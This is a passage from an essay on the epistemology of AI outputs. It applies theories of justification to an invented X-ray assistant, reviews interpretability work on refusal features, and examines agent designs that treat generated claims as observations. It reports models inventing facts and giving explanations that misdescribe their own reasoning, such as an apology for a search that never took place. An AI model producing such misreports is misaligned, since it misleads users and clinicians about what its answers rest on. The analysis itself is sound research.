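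When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the small Gemma model, it declined to answer almost every question, even about a famous player. When they removed the feature's direction from the weights, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which suggests that it interferes with recall as well as triggering a refusal. The effects were weaker in the larger models, and the interventions were about twice the size of the model's normal activations.

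Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known entities suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and named no sport, because the unfamiliar name did not suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the "known" features, the model named a seemingly random sport. But activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make it decline the same question about Michael Jordan, so this mechanism is only part of the explanation.

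A model can correctly register a name as familiar and still be wrong in what it claims about that person. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Its "known" features were weakly active, presumably because the model had learned a good deal about Karpathy, and they suppressed the refusal even though the model could not name one of his papers. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

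### Does the system have a reason?

Semantic entropy is a property of a system that can't be measured from a single answer, so an outside program has to collect ten answers and compare them. The score can give the radiologist a reason to check a report, but the assistant doesn't have that reason when it writes the report. If the program put the score into the prompt, the assistant could at least take it into account.

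Known-entity features are closer to being the system's own reason, because they are active while the model produces the answer and help determine whether it answers at all. A person who declines to answer because a name is unfamiliar has a similar signal, but can also say that the name is unfamiliar and consider how much this matters. Ferrando and colleagues tested something like the ability to report unfamiliarity by asking Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity. Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Changing the features had a large effect on refusals but only slightly shifted its answer to this question.

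The explanation a model gives for its answer may not match the actual cause either. Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure called Michael Batkin. Taken literally, the apology describes a search that never took place. According to Lindsey and colleagues' analysis, the model refused because it does so by default and nothing had switched that default off.

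An internalist would therefore probably deny that the signal is a reason the model has, since the model can't reliably report it. An externalist could accept a dependable signal as part of an answer's justification even if the model can't report it, but the Karpathy case shows that this signal is not always dependable. For Sellars, the signal would have to serve as a premise that the system can use or set aside, as John does with the look of a tie when he learns that the shop's lights mislead him. Researchers could test for this by telling a model that it often recognises scientists' names without having learned the titles of their papers. If it then declined the question about Karpathy's papers but still answered the one about Michael Jordan's sport, it would be treating familiarity as better evidence for some claims than for others.

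## Which standards of knowledge can an AI output meet?

The X-ray assistant correctly writes "There is an opacity in the left lower lung" about two patients, Anna and Ben. Anna's report depended on her film. When the radiologist swaps it for one with a clear left lung, the assistant no longer reports an opacity. Ben's report would have been the same without a film, because his doctor's request mentioned a cough and asked about pneumonia in the left lower lung, and the assistant reports an opacity there after every such request. Ben has coughed for years because he smokes, so the doctor would have sent the same request even if his lungs had been clear. In this invented example, 60 of every 100 patients with such a request do have an opacity there.

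Anna's report seems better founded than Ben's, although both are correct. Philosophers have proposed several standards that might explain the difference. They designed these standards for beliefs, and it is disputed whether the assistant has any. For the sake of comparison, suppose that it does and that the two reports express them.

### Evidence and how the belief uses it

Evidentialists think a person is justified in believing something if it fits the evidence they have. For the belief itself to be justified, the person must also hold it because of that evidence. Ben's film shows the opacity, so the assistant received good evidence for what it wrote. But it wrote the sentence because of the doctor's request, which supports saying at most that the opacity is probably there. Ben's report therefore fails this standard.

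Anna's report meets the evidentialist standard if a film can be the assistant's evidence. Many evidentialists count only mental states such as experiences and beliefs as evidence, and the numbers in an image encoder may be neither. Williamson takes a person's evidence to be what they know, so on his view we couldn't say what the assistant's evidence is until we found out whether it knows anything about the film.

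### Goldman's reliable processes

In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief's justification depends on how it came about, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains. On his view, evidence that played no part in producing the belief, such as Ben's film, can't justify it.

Goldman's theory has one rule for beliefs that don't start from other beliefs, such as perceptual ones, and another for inferences:

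- A belief that doesn't start from other beliefs is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one whose results are mostly true.
- An inferred belief is justified if the beliefs it started from were justified and the process is conditionally reliable, meaning that it tends to lead from true premises to true conclusions.

Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, but it can be below 100% and should be well above 50%. Anna's report passes if the assistant is usually right when it reads a film in this way. The process behind Ben's report is right 60% of the time, which is probably too low.

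A reliable process isn't enough to justify a belief if the person has received a warning against it. Alice sees a red vase in good light, and a friend tells her, wrongly, that it is a white vase under a red lamp. If she ignores him, her belief seems unjustified even though her eyesight is fine. Goldman therefore added the condition that the person had no other reliable process available that would have made them give up the belief. Suppose Anna's prompt included a note that the detector leaves a white patch at the lower left of every film. If the assistant could use such notes but ignored this one, her report would fail this condition, even if the note was mistaken.

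### The talking thermometer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the early reliabilist David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. But suppose a good thermometer could speak, and stated the temperature whenever someone gave it a questioning look. Its statements would be as dependable as those of a well-informed friend, so a reliabilist needs to explain why the friend knows the temperature and the thermometer doesn't.

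The thermometer's lack of beliefs might explain why it doesn't know the temperature. To test this, we can imagine a person who has beliefs about the temperature but is otherwise just like the thermometer. She responds correctly and can do nothing else with the information. If she knows the temperature, her belief must add something important that reliability can't explain. If she doesn't, a reliable belief isn't enough for knowledge.

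Reliabilists can reply that they meant to explain only what makes a belief justified, not what a belief is. This seems right, but it limits what we can conclude about machines from their theory. A record of accurate reports, however long, would not show that the X-ray assistant knows anything unless we had a separate reason to think it has beliefs.

Another objection concerns how someone finds out that a process is reliable. Jonathan Vogel's example is Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows without any reason to trust it. Each time she sees it read "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. After many such observations, she infers that the gauge is generally reliable. If the gauge does work, every step uses a reliable process, yet she has learned nothing about the gauge, because her check could never have shown it to be wrong.

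A hospital would make Roxanne's mistake if it labelled films with the assistant's own reports and then measured the assistant's accuracy against those labels, because the assistant would score 100%. Labelling the films with another model trained on the same collection of reports as the assistant would be a less obvious version of the mistake, because both models might have learned the same errors. The problem arises for reliabilism and for every other theory on which people can trust a source before they have evidence that it is reliable. Theories that forbid such trust seem to lead to scepticism.

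### Would the assistant have noticed a clear lung?

Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition most directly explains the difference between Anna and Ben. Under this condition, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it had been false. If Anna's lung had been clear, her film would have been clear too, and the assistant would not have reported an opacity. In Ben's case, it would have reported one even if his lung had been clear.

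Swapping the film is close to a direct test of sensitivity. Deleting it is less direct, because a film would still have arrived if Ben's lung had been healthy. By the same standard, a server's log can support the statement that an image file arrived, but a model's output can't if the model would have written the same statement without the file.

Sensitivity is a poor standard for mathematics, though. It could not have been false that 17 is prime, so even a lucky guess that it is prime meets the condition. Nozick also required that the person still believe the truth in slightly different circumstances. For a language model, this could mean giving the same answer when someone rewords the question, which a model that guesses would probably fail to do.

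Nozick's account has a more serious problem. Suppose the assistant can't distinguish an opacity from a certain rare kind of skin fold. Anna's report can still be sensitive, because without the opacity her film would have been clear. But if the assistant added "This is not a skin fold that looks like an opacity", that statement would not be sensitive, because the assistant would have written the same thing if there had been such a fold. On Nozick's account, the assistant could therefore know that the white area is an opacity in the lung without knowing that it isn't a fold. Nozick accepted results of this kind, but many philosophers think they refute his theory.

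Some of those philosophers prefer a condition called safety. A belief is safe if it would be true in nearly all similar situations where the person formed it in the same way. Anna's report is safe as long as misleading folds are rare among films like hers. Ben's is unsafe because many patients with the same request have clear lungs.

A statement about an X-ray can be safe without being sensitive. In a few people, the heart is on the right side of the chest. Suppose the assistant writes "The heart is on the left" under every film without using the image. The statement is true in nearly all similar cases, so it is arguably safe, but it isn't sensitive. A defender of safety can say that the assistant knows where the patient's heart is from general information about human bodies, but the radiologist would still be wrong to take the sentence as something the assistant found on the film.

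### Ability and entitlement

Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can hit the target, show skill, and hit the target *because of* that skill. If one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, the shot is skilful and hits the target, but not because of the skill. Sosa calls a belief "animal knowledge" if it is correct because of the believer's ability. Anna's report qualifies if the assistant got it right through an ability to read films. Ben's doesn't, because guessing correctly after 60% of requests is hardly an ability. The arrow blown off course and back resembles the earlier case in which the assistant mistook a skin fold for an opacity and the patient really had pneumonia in the other lung.

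Sosa's "reflective knowledge" also requires the believer to assess their own ability competently. A radiologist who knows that she is good at finding opacities, but poor at finding them behind the heart, can have reflective knowledge of what she sees. The assistant probably can't have such knowledge on its own. A hospital that has tested the assistant on films like Anna's can assess the assistant's ability, but the reflective knowledge then belongs to the hospital.

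Burge uses "entitlement" to mean warrant that doesn't require access to reasons. He contrasts it with justification, in which a person can reach the reasons by reflection. Young children and animals can be entitled to beliefs about what they see even though they can't explain why they should trust their eyes. Their entitlement comes from perceptual systems that reliably represent their normal surroundings.

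This entitlement is hard to apply to a machine, though it seems to suit one that can't give its reasons. It starts from perception in Burge's sense, which requires a sensory system with an evolved function. Anna's report could meet Burge's standard only if training can take the place of evolution and "opacity" is something a system can perceive. Ben's report would fail even then, because it didn't come from the film.

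Infallibilists have the strictest standard. They think a person's evidence must guarantee that the belief is true, so that nobody with the same evidence could be wrong. Anna's film could have looked the same with a skin fold in that place, so neither her report nor Ben's meets this standard. Most epistemologists reject infallibilism because it would exclude most of what people ordinarily count as knowledge. Some AI outputs come closer to meeting the standard. If a model writes a mathematical proof and a correctly working program confirms every step, the theorem follows from the axioms. But anyone relying on the proof still has to assume that the program and the computer worked correctly.

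### Was the system designed to produce truths?

A process can also be reliable by accident. In one of Alvin Plantinga's examples, a brain lesion causes a man to believe that he has a brain lesion. The belief is true whenever the lesion produces it, but he doesn't know it. In 1993 Plantinga proposed that a belief has warrant only if it meets four conditions:

1. The faculties that produced it were working properly.
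2. The environment was similar enough to the one they were designed for.
3. The part of the design plan responsible for the belief was aimed at producing true beliefs.
4. The plan is a good one, so a belief that it produces in such an environment has a high probability of being true.

Plantinga thinks a design plan could exist without a designer, since evolution might provide one, but the clearest example of something with a design plan is a manufactured object such as a radio. AI systems are also manufactured, so the idea of a design plan applies more easily to them than to people. The aim of their design is less clear, because developers usually train one model in several ways.

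**Next-token training** rewards a model for giving a high probability to whatever comes next in its training texts. This can conflict with truth. Suppose 70% of the texts that mention how much of the brain people use repeat the myth that it is 10%, and 30% correct it. If a model gives the myth a probability of q, its average penalty is

−(0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln (1 − q)).

The penalty is lowest, about 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that is almost certain of the truth, with q at 0.01, has a penalty of about 3.23. Training would therefore push that model away from the truth, towards the mixture of truth and error in the texts.

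A part of a system can have a more specific function than the process that shaped it. Evolution didn't aim at truth, but eyesight has the function of informing animals about their surroundings. On the account that Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan developed, a trait's function is whatever it does that explains why it exists. So even if next-token training doesn't aim at truth, a mechanism in the model could have the function of producing truths if training preserved it because it produced true completions about capital cities.

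But training would have preserved the mechanism equally well for producing *common* completions, because when nearly all the texts about capitals are correct, the true completion is also the common one. Philosophers of biology have a similar dispute about frogs, which snap at flies and also at small dark pellets. Most small dark moving things in the frog's usual habitat are edible insects, so evolution alone doesn't settle whether the frog's detector is for finding food or for finding small dark things. Testing a model on widespread misconceptions can show whether its output follows what is true or what is common, but it may not show which of these the mechanism is *for*.

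**Training on human preferences** is aimed at approval. People compare answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. Raters who can check the facts and care about them will often prefer the true answer, but if they can't check an obscure date, they may prefer an answer that sounds certain or agrees with what they already think. Plantinga would not count every useful belief as aimed at truth. His example is a seriously ill person whose optimism goes beyond the evidence. The optimism may come from a faculty that is working as it should, but whose purpose is to help the person recover.

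**Training on checkable answers** comes closest to satisfying Plantinga's third condition. Developers give the model a problem with a known solution, and a program rewards the model if its final answer matches. If the recorded solutions are correct, a false answer gets no reward, however plausible it sounds. But the program may not check the reasoning, so a model can be rewarded for an answer it reached through two errors that cancel out. This training also works only for questions that somebody can check. If the X-ray assistant were rewarded for agreeing with radiologists' reports, its training would aim at what radiologists write. Rewarding reports that agree with later CT scans would aim the training at what is in the lung instead.

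Another view is that an artefact's purpose comes from its makers' intentions. On this view, if the developers wanted true answers, the design was aimed at truth whatever the training rewarded, and a model that repeats the myth about the brain fails only because the design plan was poor. Plantinga's third condition is then easy to satisfy, and the difficult question is whether the model meets his fourth, which is about reliability.

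His condition on the environment is useful for describing invented images. If the training data never contained a question whose image was missing, a model that describes a missing X-ray may be doing what it was trained to do in circumstances that the training didn't cover, which isn't necessarily a malfunction. People have similar failures. The hollow side of a mask looks like an ordinary face bulging outwards because human vision developed where nearly all faces bulge outwards, and nobody concludes that the viewer's eyesight is faulty. A model's normal circumstances may differ from a person's, though, so a task that seems ordinary to a doctor could be outside the environment for which the model has any warrant.

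The assistant could also produce Ben's report without malfunctioning. If it learned from reports that came with doctors' requests, its training may have rewarded expecting an opacity after such a request. The report fails because that plan is right only 60% of the time. Anna's report passes if the assistant's training on films counts as aimed at truth and her film resembles the films in that training.

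### How the two reports compare

| Standard | What it requires | Anna's report | Ben's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidentialism | The belief fits the evidence, and the person holds it because of that evidence | Passes if the film can be the assistant's evidence | Fails |
| Goldman's reliabilism | A reliable process produced the belief, and no available process would have overturned it | Passes | Fails at 60% |
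| Sensitivity | The person would not have believed it if it had been false | Passes | Fails |
| Safety | The belief would be true in nearly all similar cases | Passes if misleading skin folds are rare | Fails at 60% |
| Proper function | Faculties designed for truth worked properly in a suitable environment, under a good plan | Passes if the training was aimed at truth | Fails at 60% |
| Animal knowledge | The belief is correct because of an ability | Passes | Fails |
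| Reflective knowledge | The believer also competently assesses that ability | Fails for the assistant alone | Fails |
| Burge's perceptual entitlement | A reliable perceptual system produced the belief | Doubtful | Fails |
| Infallibilism | The evidence guarantees the truth | Fails | Fails |

If 99 of every 100 patients with Ben's kind of request had an opacity, his report would pass Goldman's test and arguably be safe. It would still not be sensitive, because Ben's doctor would have sent the same request if his lung were clear, and the assistant would still have reported an opacity. That may not matter if the radiologist wants to know whether Ben has an opacity, since a 99% reliable request form is very good evidence. But she received the form along with the film, so the report gives her no new information.

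### Which process was it?

Under Goldman's theory, the verdict on Ben's report also depends on how we describe the process that produced it. The 60% applies to reporting an opacity after a certain kind of request. We could equally describe the process as "reporting on a chest X-ray with this assistant", which also produced Anna's report. The two reports would then have the same reliability and the same status. Epistemologists call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem.

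The problem is just as serious for a text answer. In an invented example, a user asks when a little-known composer was born, and the model finds a document and gives the correct date.

| Description of the process | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| Answering a question | 95% |
| Answering a question about an obscure person's birth date | 60% |
| Answering with a retrieved document | 99% |

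We can accurately describe the same AI answer as an answer to a question, an answer with a retrieved document, or an answer about an obscure birth date. If a justified belief must come from a process that is right at least 90% of the time, the answer is justified under the first two descriptions but not the third.

If we combine the descriptions, we can't calculate from the table how accurate the model's answers about obscure birth dates are when it has a retrieved document. Suppose a tester has 1,000 answers given with a retrieved document, of which 10 are wrong and 20 are about obscure birth dates. The accuracy of those 20 answers is 50% if they include all 10 errors and 100% if they include none, and the table's figures fit both cases.

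The tester therefore has to measure the narrower group separately, and may have too few cases to do it well. If 12 of the 20 answers were right, the long-run accuracy could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%.

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes there is one near the house. Only a repeatable type of process can be reliable or unreliable, and the series of events in her eyes and brain happens only once. That series belongs to countless types, including forming a belief by sight and identifying a tree from the shape of its leaves. It is also a case of identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually an unreliable process, although here the obstruction is a window.

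A reliabilist needs a rule for picking the relevant type of process, and Conee and Feldman think the rule must meet three conditions. It must be a general principle rather than a choice made case by case to get the desired verdict. It must give plausible results about which beliefs are justified. It must also pick types by how the process works, because a type such as "belief based on adequate evidence" would turn reliabilism into evidentialism. Without such a rule, they argue, the theory is no more informative than saying that the "suitable type" of horse wins races.

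Conee and Feldman doubt that any rule will succeed in picking out the type of process whose reliability matters, and they call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Ordinary types such as "a quick glance" are too broad, since a glance is enough to know that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. "Reading an X-ray" also covers both finding a large opacity and counting faint spots a few millimetres across.

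### Possible solutions for AI systems

Other philosophers are more optimistic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their proposals. Jack Lyons proposes that the relevant process is the complete algorithm behind the belief, plus the values of any psychological factors that affect it in a regular way, such as the light or the person's attention. Smith's process would then be something like recognising objects from a certain pattern on the retina in a certain light.

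This might work better for AI systems than for people, because engineers can inspect and change an AI system's internal states. But described generally enough, a language model performs the same kind of calculation for every answer, which would bring us back to the 95%. A more informative description would say which route the model took, such as whether it read the date in the document or recalled it from its weights. Experiments that edit the document or intervene on internal features can help distinguish these routes. A model may also use more than one route for the same answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done when it reached "Austin" through both a direct link and an intermediate step, Texas.

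James Beebe also starts from algorithms but uses statistics to choose among them. He takes the broadest type of algorithm and narrows it until dividing it further would not change its reliability. For example, one might divide answers given with a retrieved document by whether the document states the date, then by whether two people in it have the same name. The philosophers Dutant and Olsson object that the procedure either fails to pick a single type or narrows it so far that reliability becomes the same thing as truth. The second problem arises easily with a language model. A model that always picks the most probable token should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so the type "answering this exact prompt" is 100% reliable if the answer is true and 0% reliable if it is false. Every true answer would then count as reliably produced, including Ben's report.

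Olsson proposes using whatever type ordinary people would name. When people name an object, they strongly prefer a middle level of description, such as "dog" over "animal" or "labrador". In an experiment by Martin Jönsson, people watched clips of characters reaching conclusions, and they also tended to agree on which verb described how each character did it. Someone watching the model find the document might say "It looked it up". But that description could be wrong, because a model can search for a document and then answer from memory. People often describe one another wrongly too, despite having far more practice with human beings.

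Another response is that other theories of justification have the same problem. Evidentialists say that a belief must be based on the evidence, and Juan Comesaña argues that explaining "based on" raises the same difficulty. Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification. It arises whenever people defend a belief by saying that they reasoned in a reliable way, because that reasoning also belongs to many types. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that Bishop's examples don't show this and that some theories escape. Even if Bishop is right, the problem remains unsolved, and the verdict on the composer's birth date would still depend on the description.

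Goldman himself came to think that a person can recognise a reliable process without being able to specify it. In his example, Geraldine makes more than 80% of her basketball shots using roughly the same technique, and her friend Henry can tell that her technique is reliable even if he can't describe it. This is convincing when conditions stay roughly the same. But if Geraldine had only ever shot from close to the basket, Henry would have little idea how she would do from the halfway line. Similarly, most of a language model's record may come from questions easier than the one it is now answering.

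A process's reliability can also change over time, which creates a similar difficulty. Weather forecasts, for example, are better than they were twenty years ago. A software company can replace the model behind a product overnight and keep the name. Last month's test results would then apply to a different system, even though users would say they were still asking the same assistant.

A hospital can decide what to measure without solving the philosophical problem. It can group cases by factors it has reason to think affect accuracy, such as whether the output changes when someone swaps the film, and report the result and the number of cases for each group. The groups will depend on the hospital's purpose. A reliabilist theory of justification needs more than this, because whether the assistant's belief is justified shouldn't depend on the hospital's interests.

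### A separate concept for language models?

Some AI researchers have used a much simpler standard. Since 2019 they have counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". By this definition, a model could count as knowing a fact even if it gives a wrong answer when the sentence is worded slightly differently.

In 2024, a group of researchers criticised this loose use of "knowledge" and adapted standard philosophical definitions to language models, with tests for the most relevant ones. A formal definition has to specify things that philosophers often leave to common sense. If knowledge is true belief, for example, testers must decide whether a model believes that Berlin is Germany's capital when it completes a sentence about the capital correctly but also agrees that it is Munich. The researchers also asked 100 professional philosophers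 and computer scientists which definitions they preferred and whether language models can be said to know things. The survey recorded what experts thought about the models of that time, but a preference for one definition doesn't show that any model meets it.

The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul suggested in 2024 that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which a model shows by successfully generating text for a particular kind of task. They distinguish this from the "worldly knowledge" that people have. They take a model's success as evidence that it has inferred the structure of the task, and they think this structure may reflect causes and objects in the real world. A model might therefore build some worldly knowledge out of instrumental knowledge, although Yildirim and Paul admit that this idea requires a leap of faith.

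Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject both parts of the proposal. They argue that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic, because both are tools that people use for their own purposes, and they regard a language model as the same kind of tool. They also object to the word "instrumental", which psychologists use for what a person or animal learns by acting and seeing what happens, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food. Predicting the next word involves no such action.

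Their main argument is that prediction can't produce an understanding of causes. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red light on a wall can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing the colours, or what would change the sequence. People acquire the idea of a cause by doing things and watching others do them, while a language model only continues patterns.

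The example shows that good prediction doesn't *guarantee* an understanding of causes, which is weaker than Goddu and colleagues' claim that no amount of prediction could produce one. A model's training texts also describe people repairing traffic lights, switching them off and observing the result, so predicting those texts well might require some representation of what would happen if someone intervened. Researchers can investigate whether a particular model has such a representation. The comparison with an abacus is also incomplete, since being useful to people doesn't rule out knowledge. A guide dog serves its owner's purposes and may still know the way home. Goddu and colleagues could answer that a dog also has its own purposes, and they deny that a language model does.

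Anna's and Ben's cases show another weakness in the idea of instrumental knowledge. If successful output is enough, the assistant had as much instrumental knowledge in Ben's case as in Anna's. Yildirim and Paul could require success across many altered cases, and the film swap would then distinguish the two cases. But that requirement would be very similar to sensitivity or reliability, so using a new name for what language models have doesn't remove the need to distinguish a well-founded answer from a lucky one.

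Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state explains a whole pattern of responses that fit the rule. The assistant might, for example, tacitly know how opacities differ from healthy lung. This would concern its general abilities and leave open whether any one report about a patient is warranted.

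In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, Thalmann (2026) applies several of these ideas to a neural network called CLERE. Internalists could credit it with something like knowledge if its degrees of confidence were well calibrated and local checks on the evidence supported them. Externalists could treat it as a belief-forming process, but its outputs would have warrant only where people test and correct it. Thalmann concludes that CLERE is an instrument and that the competence belongs mainly to the people and procedures around it. This conclusion fits Sosa's reflective knowledge well, because the hospital, rather than the assistant, can assess the assistant's record. It is less convincing for animal knowledge, because a young radiologist has the ability to read a film herself even though she also owes her training and correction to others.

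### Old disagreements and new ones

Replacing the machine with a person can show whether a disagreement is really about AI. Suppose Clara reads chest films as accurately as the assistant and can't say how she does it. Reliabilists who accept that chick sorters know which chicks are male will probably accept that Clara knows about Anna's opacity. Someone who agrees with BonJour about Norman, the clairvoyant, will doubt that she does. They would disagree in the same way if the assistant wrote the report, so their disagreement is the old one about whether people need access to their reasons in order to know something. The generality problem, the choice between sensitivity and safety, and the dispute about infallibilism also remain when a person replaces the machine.

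When Clara takes over, nobody doubts that she has beliefs and can perceive things, so the talking thermometer is no longer relevant. Burge's standard also becomes much easier to apply, because she has evolved eyes and the abilities that a person builds on them. The disagreements about belief and perception do concern AI, but the answers depend partly on older theories of both.

Clara's training and a model's differ only partly in what they aim at. As a student, Clara probably got better marks when her reports agreed with her teachers', so her training also rewarded agreement. But she may want to know what is wrong with the patient, and if a CT scan shows that her teachers were mistaken, she has a reason to stop imitating them. If a model learns only from radiologists' reports, nothing comparable pushes it to stop imitating them unless its developers add the scan results to its training.

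## Does warrant survive when a claim passes between tools, models and people?

Anna's X-ray result may pass through several programs and people before anyone acts on it. A scanner makes the film, a detection program marks suspicious areas, a language model turns the marks into sentences, and a doctor reads the report and tells Anna. Even if the film gives good grounds for believing she has an opacity, the doctor needs to know whether the report still does after those steps.

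### Copies of copies

Dretske held that information survives copying. Under his "xerox principle", if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. For example, if the sound reaching someone's ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske thought information could not flow without this principle.

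This is one of his reasons for requiring a signal to make a fact certain. Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough. The sentence in Anna's report makes it 0.91 probable that the detector marked an opacity, and the mark makes it 0.91 probable that there is one. If the sentence matters only as evidence of the mark, the probability of an opacity given the sentence is

0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × q,

where q is the probability of an opacity when the detector made no mark. If q is zero, the result is 0.83, so both links meet the threshold but the chain doesn't. The chain would reach 0.9 only if q were about 0.8, which would mean that most of the opacities the language model made up happened to be real.

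A longer chain loses more. The probabilities below are invented.

| Link | Probability that it holds |
|---|---|
| The filed report matches the language model's draft | 0.99 |
| The draft matches the detector's mark | 0.97 |
| The mark corresponds to a white area on the film | 0.92 |
| The white area is in the lung and isn't a skin fold | 0.90 |

If the links fail independently and the claim is true only when all four hold, its probability is about 0.80. A perfect language model would raise this to 0.82, whereas ruling out skin folds would raise it to 0.88.

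A chain can also lose information that it had at an earlier step. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two models that confidently missed every case of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Yet the researchers could detect the condition with a linear probe on the models' internal representations. They attribute the failure partly to a weak representation and partly to suppression at the output. Some information about the pneumothorax had therefore passed through the image encoder, but a doctor who reads only the text can't recover it.

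One remedy is to compare a claim at two points in the chain. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) presents RAD-LINTER, a small language model that compares the wording of a report with the scores of an image classifier. After training on 1,816 examples, it correctly classified 98.5% of pairs as consistent or inconsistent in a controlled test, compared with 80.5% for a set of fixed rules. But the comparison can't reveal a mistake that the classifier and the report share, such as identifying a skin fold as an opacity. The researchers have yet to test whether the warnings help doctors correct reports.

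### When a guess comes back as an observation

A claim can also gain unwarranted credibility. This is a particular risk in agents, programs in which a language model calls tools, such as a database or another model, and uses the results to decide what to do next. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, an unreviewed preprint from January 2026, Romanchuk and Bondar argue that common agent designs treat a guess as an observation because it arrived through a tool.

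They define the warrant of a claim P as a pair:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

A claim rests on observations and on the inference rules that lead from them to the claim. Each rule needs independent support, as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm has. A step increases the claim's warrant only if it adds an observation or a validated rule. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly warranted claim passes through an interface and the system then treats it as strongly warranted, without any new observation or validated rule.

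Romanchuk and Bondar divide tools into three classes:

- **Observers**, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world.
- **Computations**, such as sorting and filtering, transform existing observations by fixed rules.
- **Generators**, such as language models, produce new claims, which should not count as observations.

Their sample program shows what happens when software ignores these classes:

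1. A language model receives a task and calls a tool named "risk expert".
2. The tool passes the question to a second language model, which might answer "High risk".
3. The program adds this answer to the context with the same "tool" label that it would give to a database result.
4. The first model recommends an action on the basis of that result.

In a medical example, a model produces the hypothesis "Pneumonia, prescribe amoxicillin" with a confidence of 0.65. Once the software records this as an observation, the system may state the diagnosis without qualification. Someone who later investigates the decision can trace it only as far as the expert tool, because nobody can list the observations behind the tool's answer.

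Romanchuk and Bondar call this an architectural version of the Gettier problem, since the claim's status is unconnected to what would make it true. The comparison fits only some cases, because a Gettier case requires a true belief and a laundered diagnosis may be false.

Their remedy is to label tools by class and keep generated claims out of the observations. This would prevent the error in the sample program, but labeling the tool isn't always enough. A query to a patient database counts as an observer, yet the entry it returns may be a report a language model wrote last year. The software would then record a generated claim as an observation even though every tool was labeled correctly. Their sample code for the remedy also rates computed results as weak, although their definition allows such results to serve as observations.

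### The self-licensing theorem

Romanchuk and Bondar also present a "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing", which rests on three assumptions:

1. The software treats the agent's own statements and the results of tools as interchangeable claims of the same type.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever class of tool produced it.
3. It decides whether to assert each claim outright, assert it conditionally or refuse it, and text from language models can influence this decision.

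Romanchuk and Bondar claim that circular justification is then inevitable. In their proof sketch, the agent's model produces a claim, p₁. A tool passes p₁ to a second model, which returns p₂. Under the second assumption, p₂ counts as an observation, and under the third, it can influence the status of p₁. Since both claims are of the same type, they conclude that the status of p₁ depends on a product of the same process that generated p₁, which means the agent has in effect confirmed its own claim.

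This conclusion doesn't follow, because two claims can be of the same type without coming from the same process. When a radiologist asks a colleague for a second opinion, both opinions are claims by radiologists, but the second can still be good evidence. The support is circular only if the second opinion depends on the first. That could happen in the sample program if the second model receives p₁ and simply agrees with it. A tester can check this by asking the second model the same question without p₁, or with the opposite claim in its place.

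"Inevitable" is also too strong, since the assumptions allow the agent to consult another model but don't require it to. The argument does show that nothing in such software prevents circular support, which is enough reason to change the software.

### What a second opinion is worth

Romanchuk and Bondar think better models can't solve the problem, because even an ideal language model produces claims rather than observations. But a generated claim can be evidence if someone has measured how often the model is wrong.

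Suppose 30% of patients like Anna have an opacity. A model reports an opacity in 80% of the patients who have one (hits) and in 20% of those who don't (false alarms). Among 1,000 patients, it correctly reports 240 opacities and wrongly reports 140. So when it reports an opacity, the probability that the patient has one is 240 ÷ 380, or 0.63.

The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

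new odds = old odds × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The odds before the report are 3 to 7, and the report multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. A matching report from a second model with the same error rates multiplies them by 4 again if the two models' errors are independent. That is, among patients with an opacity, the second model is no more likely to miss it when the first does, and among patients without one, it is no more likely to raise a false alarm when the first does.

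| Reports of an opacity | Odds multiplied by | Probability of an opacity |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0.30 |
| One model | 4 | 0.63 |
| The model and an exact copy of it | 4 | 0.63 |
| The model and another that repeats its answer half the time and otherwise judges independently | 6 | 0.72 |
| Two models with independent errors | 16 | 0.87 |

Software that treats the copy as an independent source computes 0.87 when the evidence supports only 0.63. The robot made the same kind of mistake when it used its map twice.

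Error rates matter as much as independence. MedGemma was the most accurate model overall in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*. It detected 95% of cases of atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, but also reported atelectasis in 68% of cases without it. A positive report from MedGemma therefore multiplies the odds of atelectasis by only 1.4, which would raise a probability of 30% to 37%.

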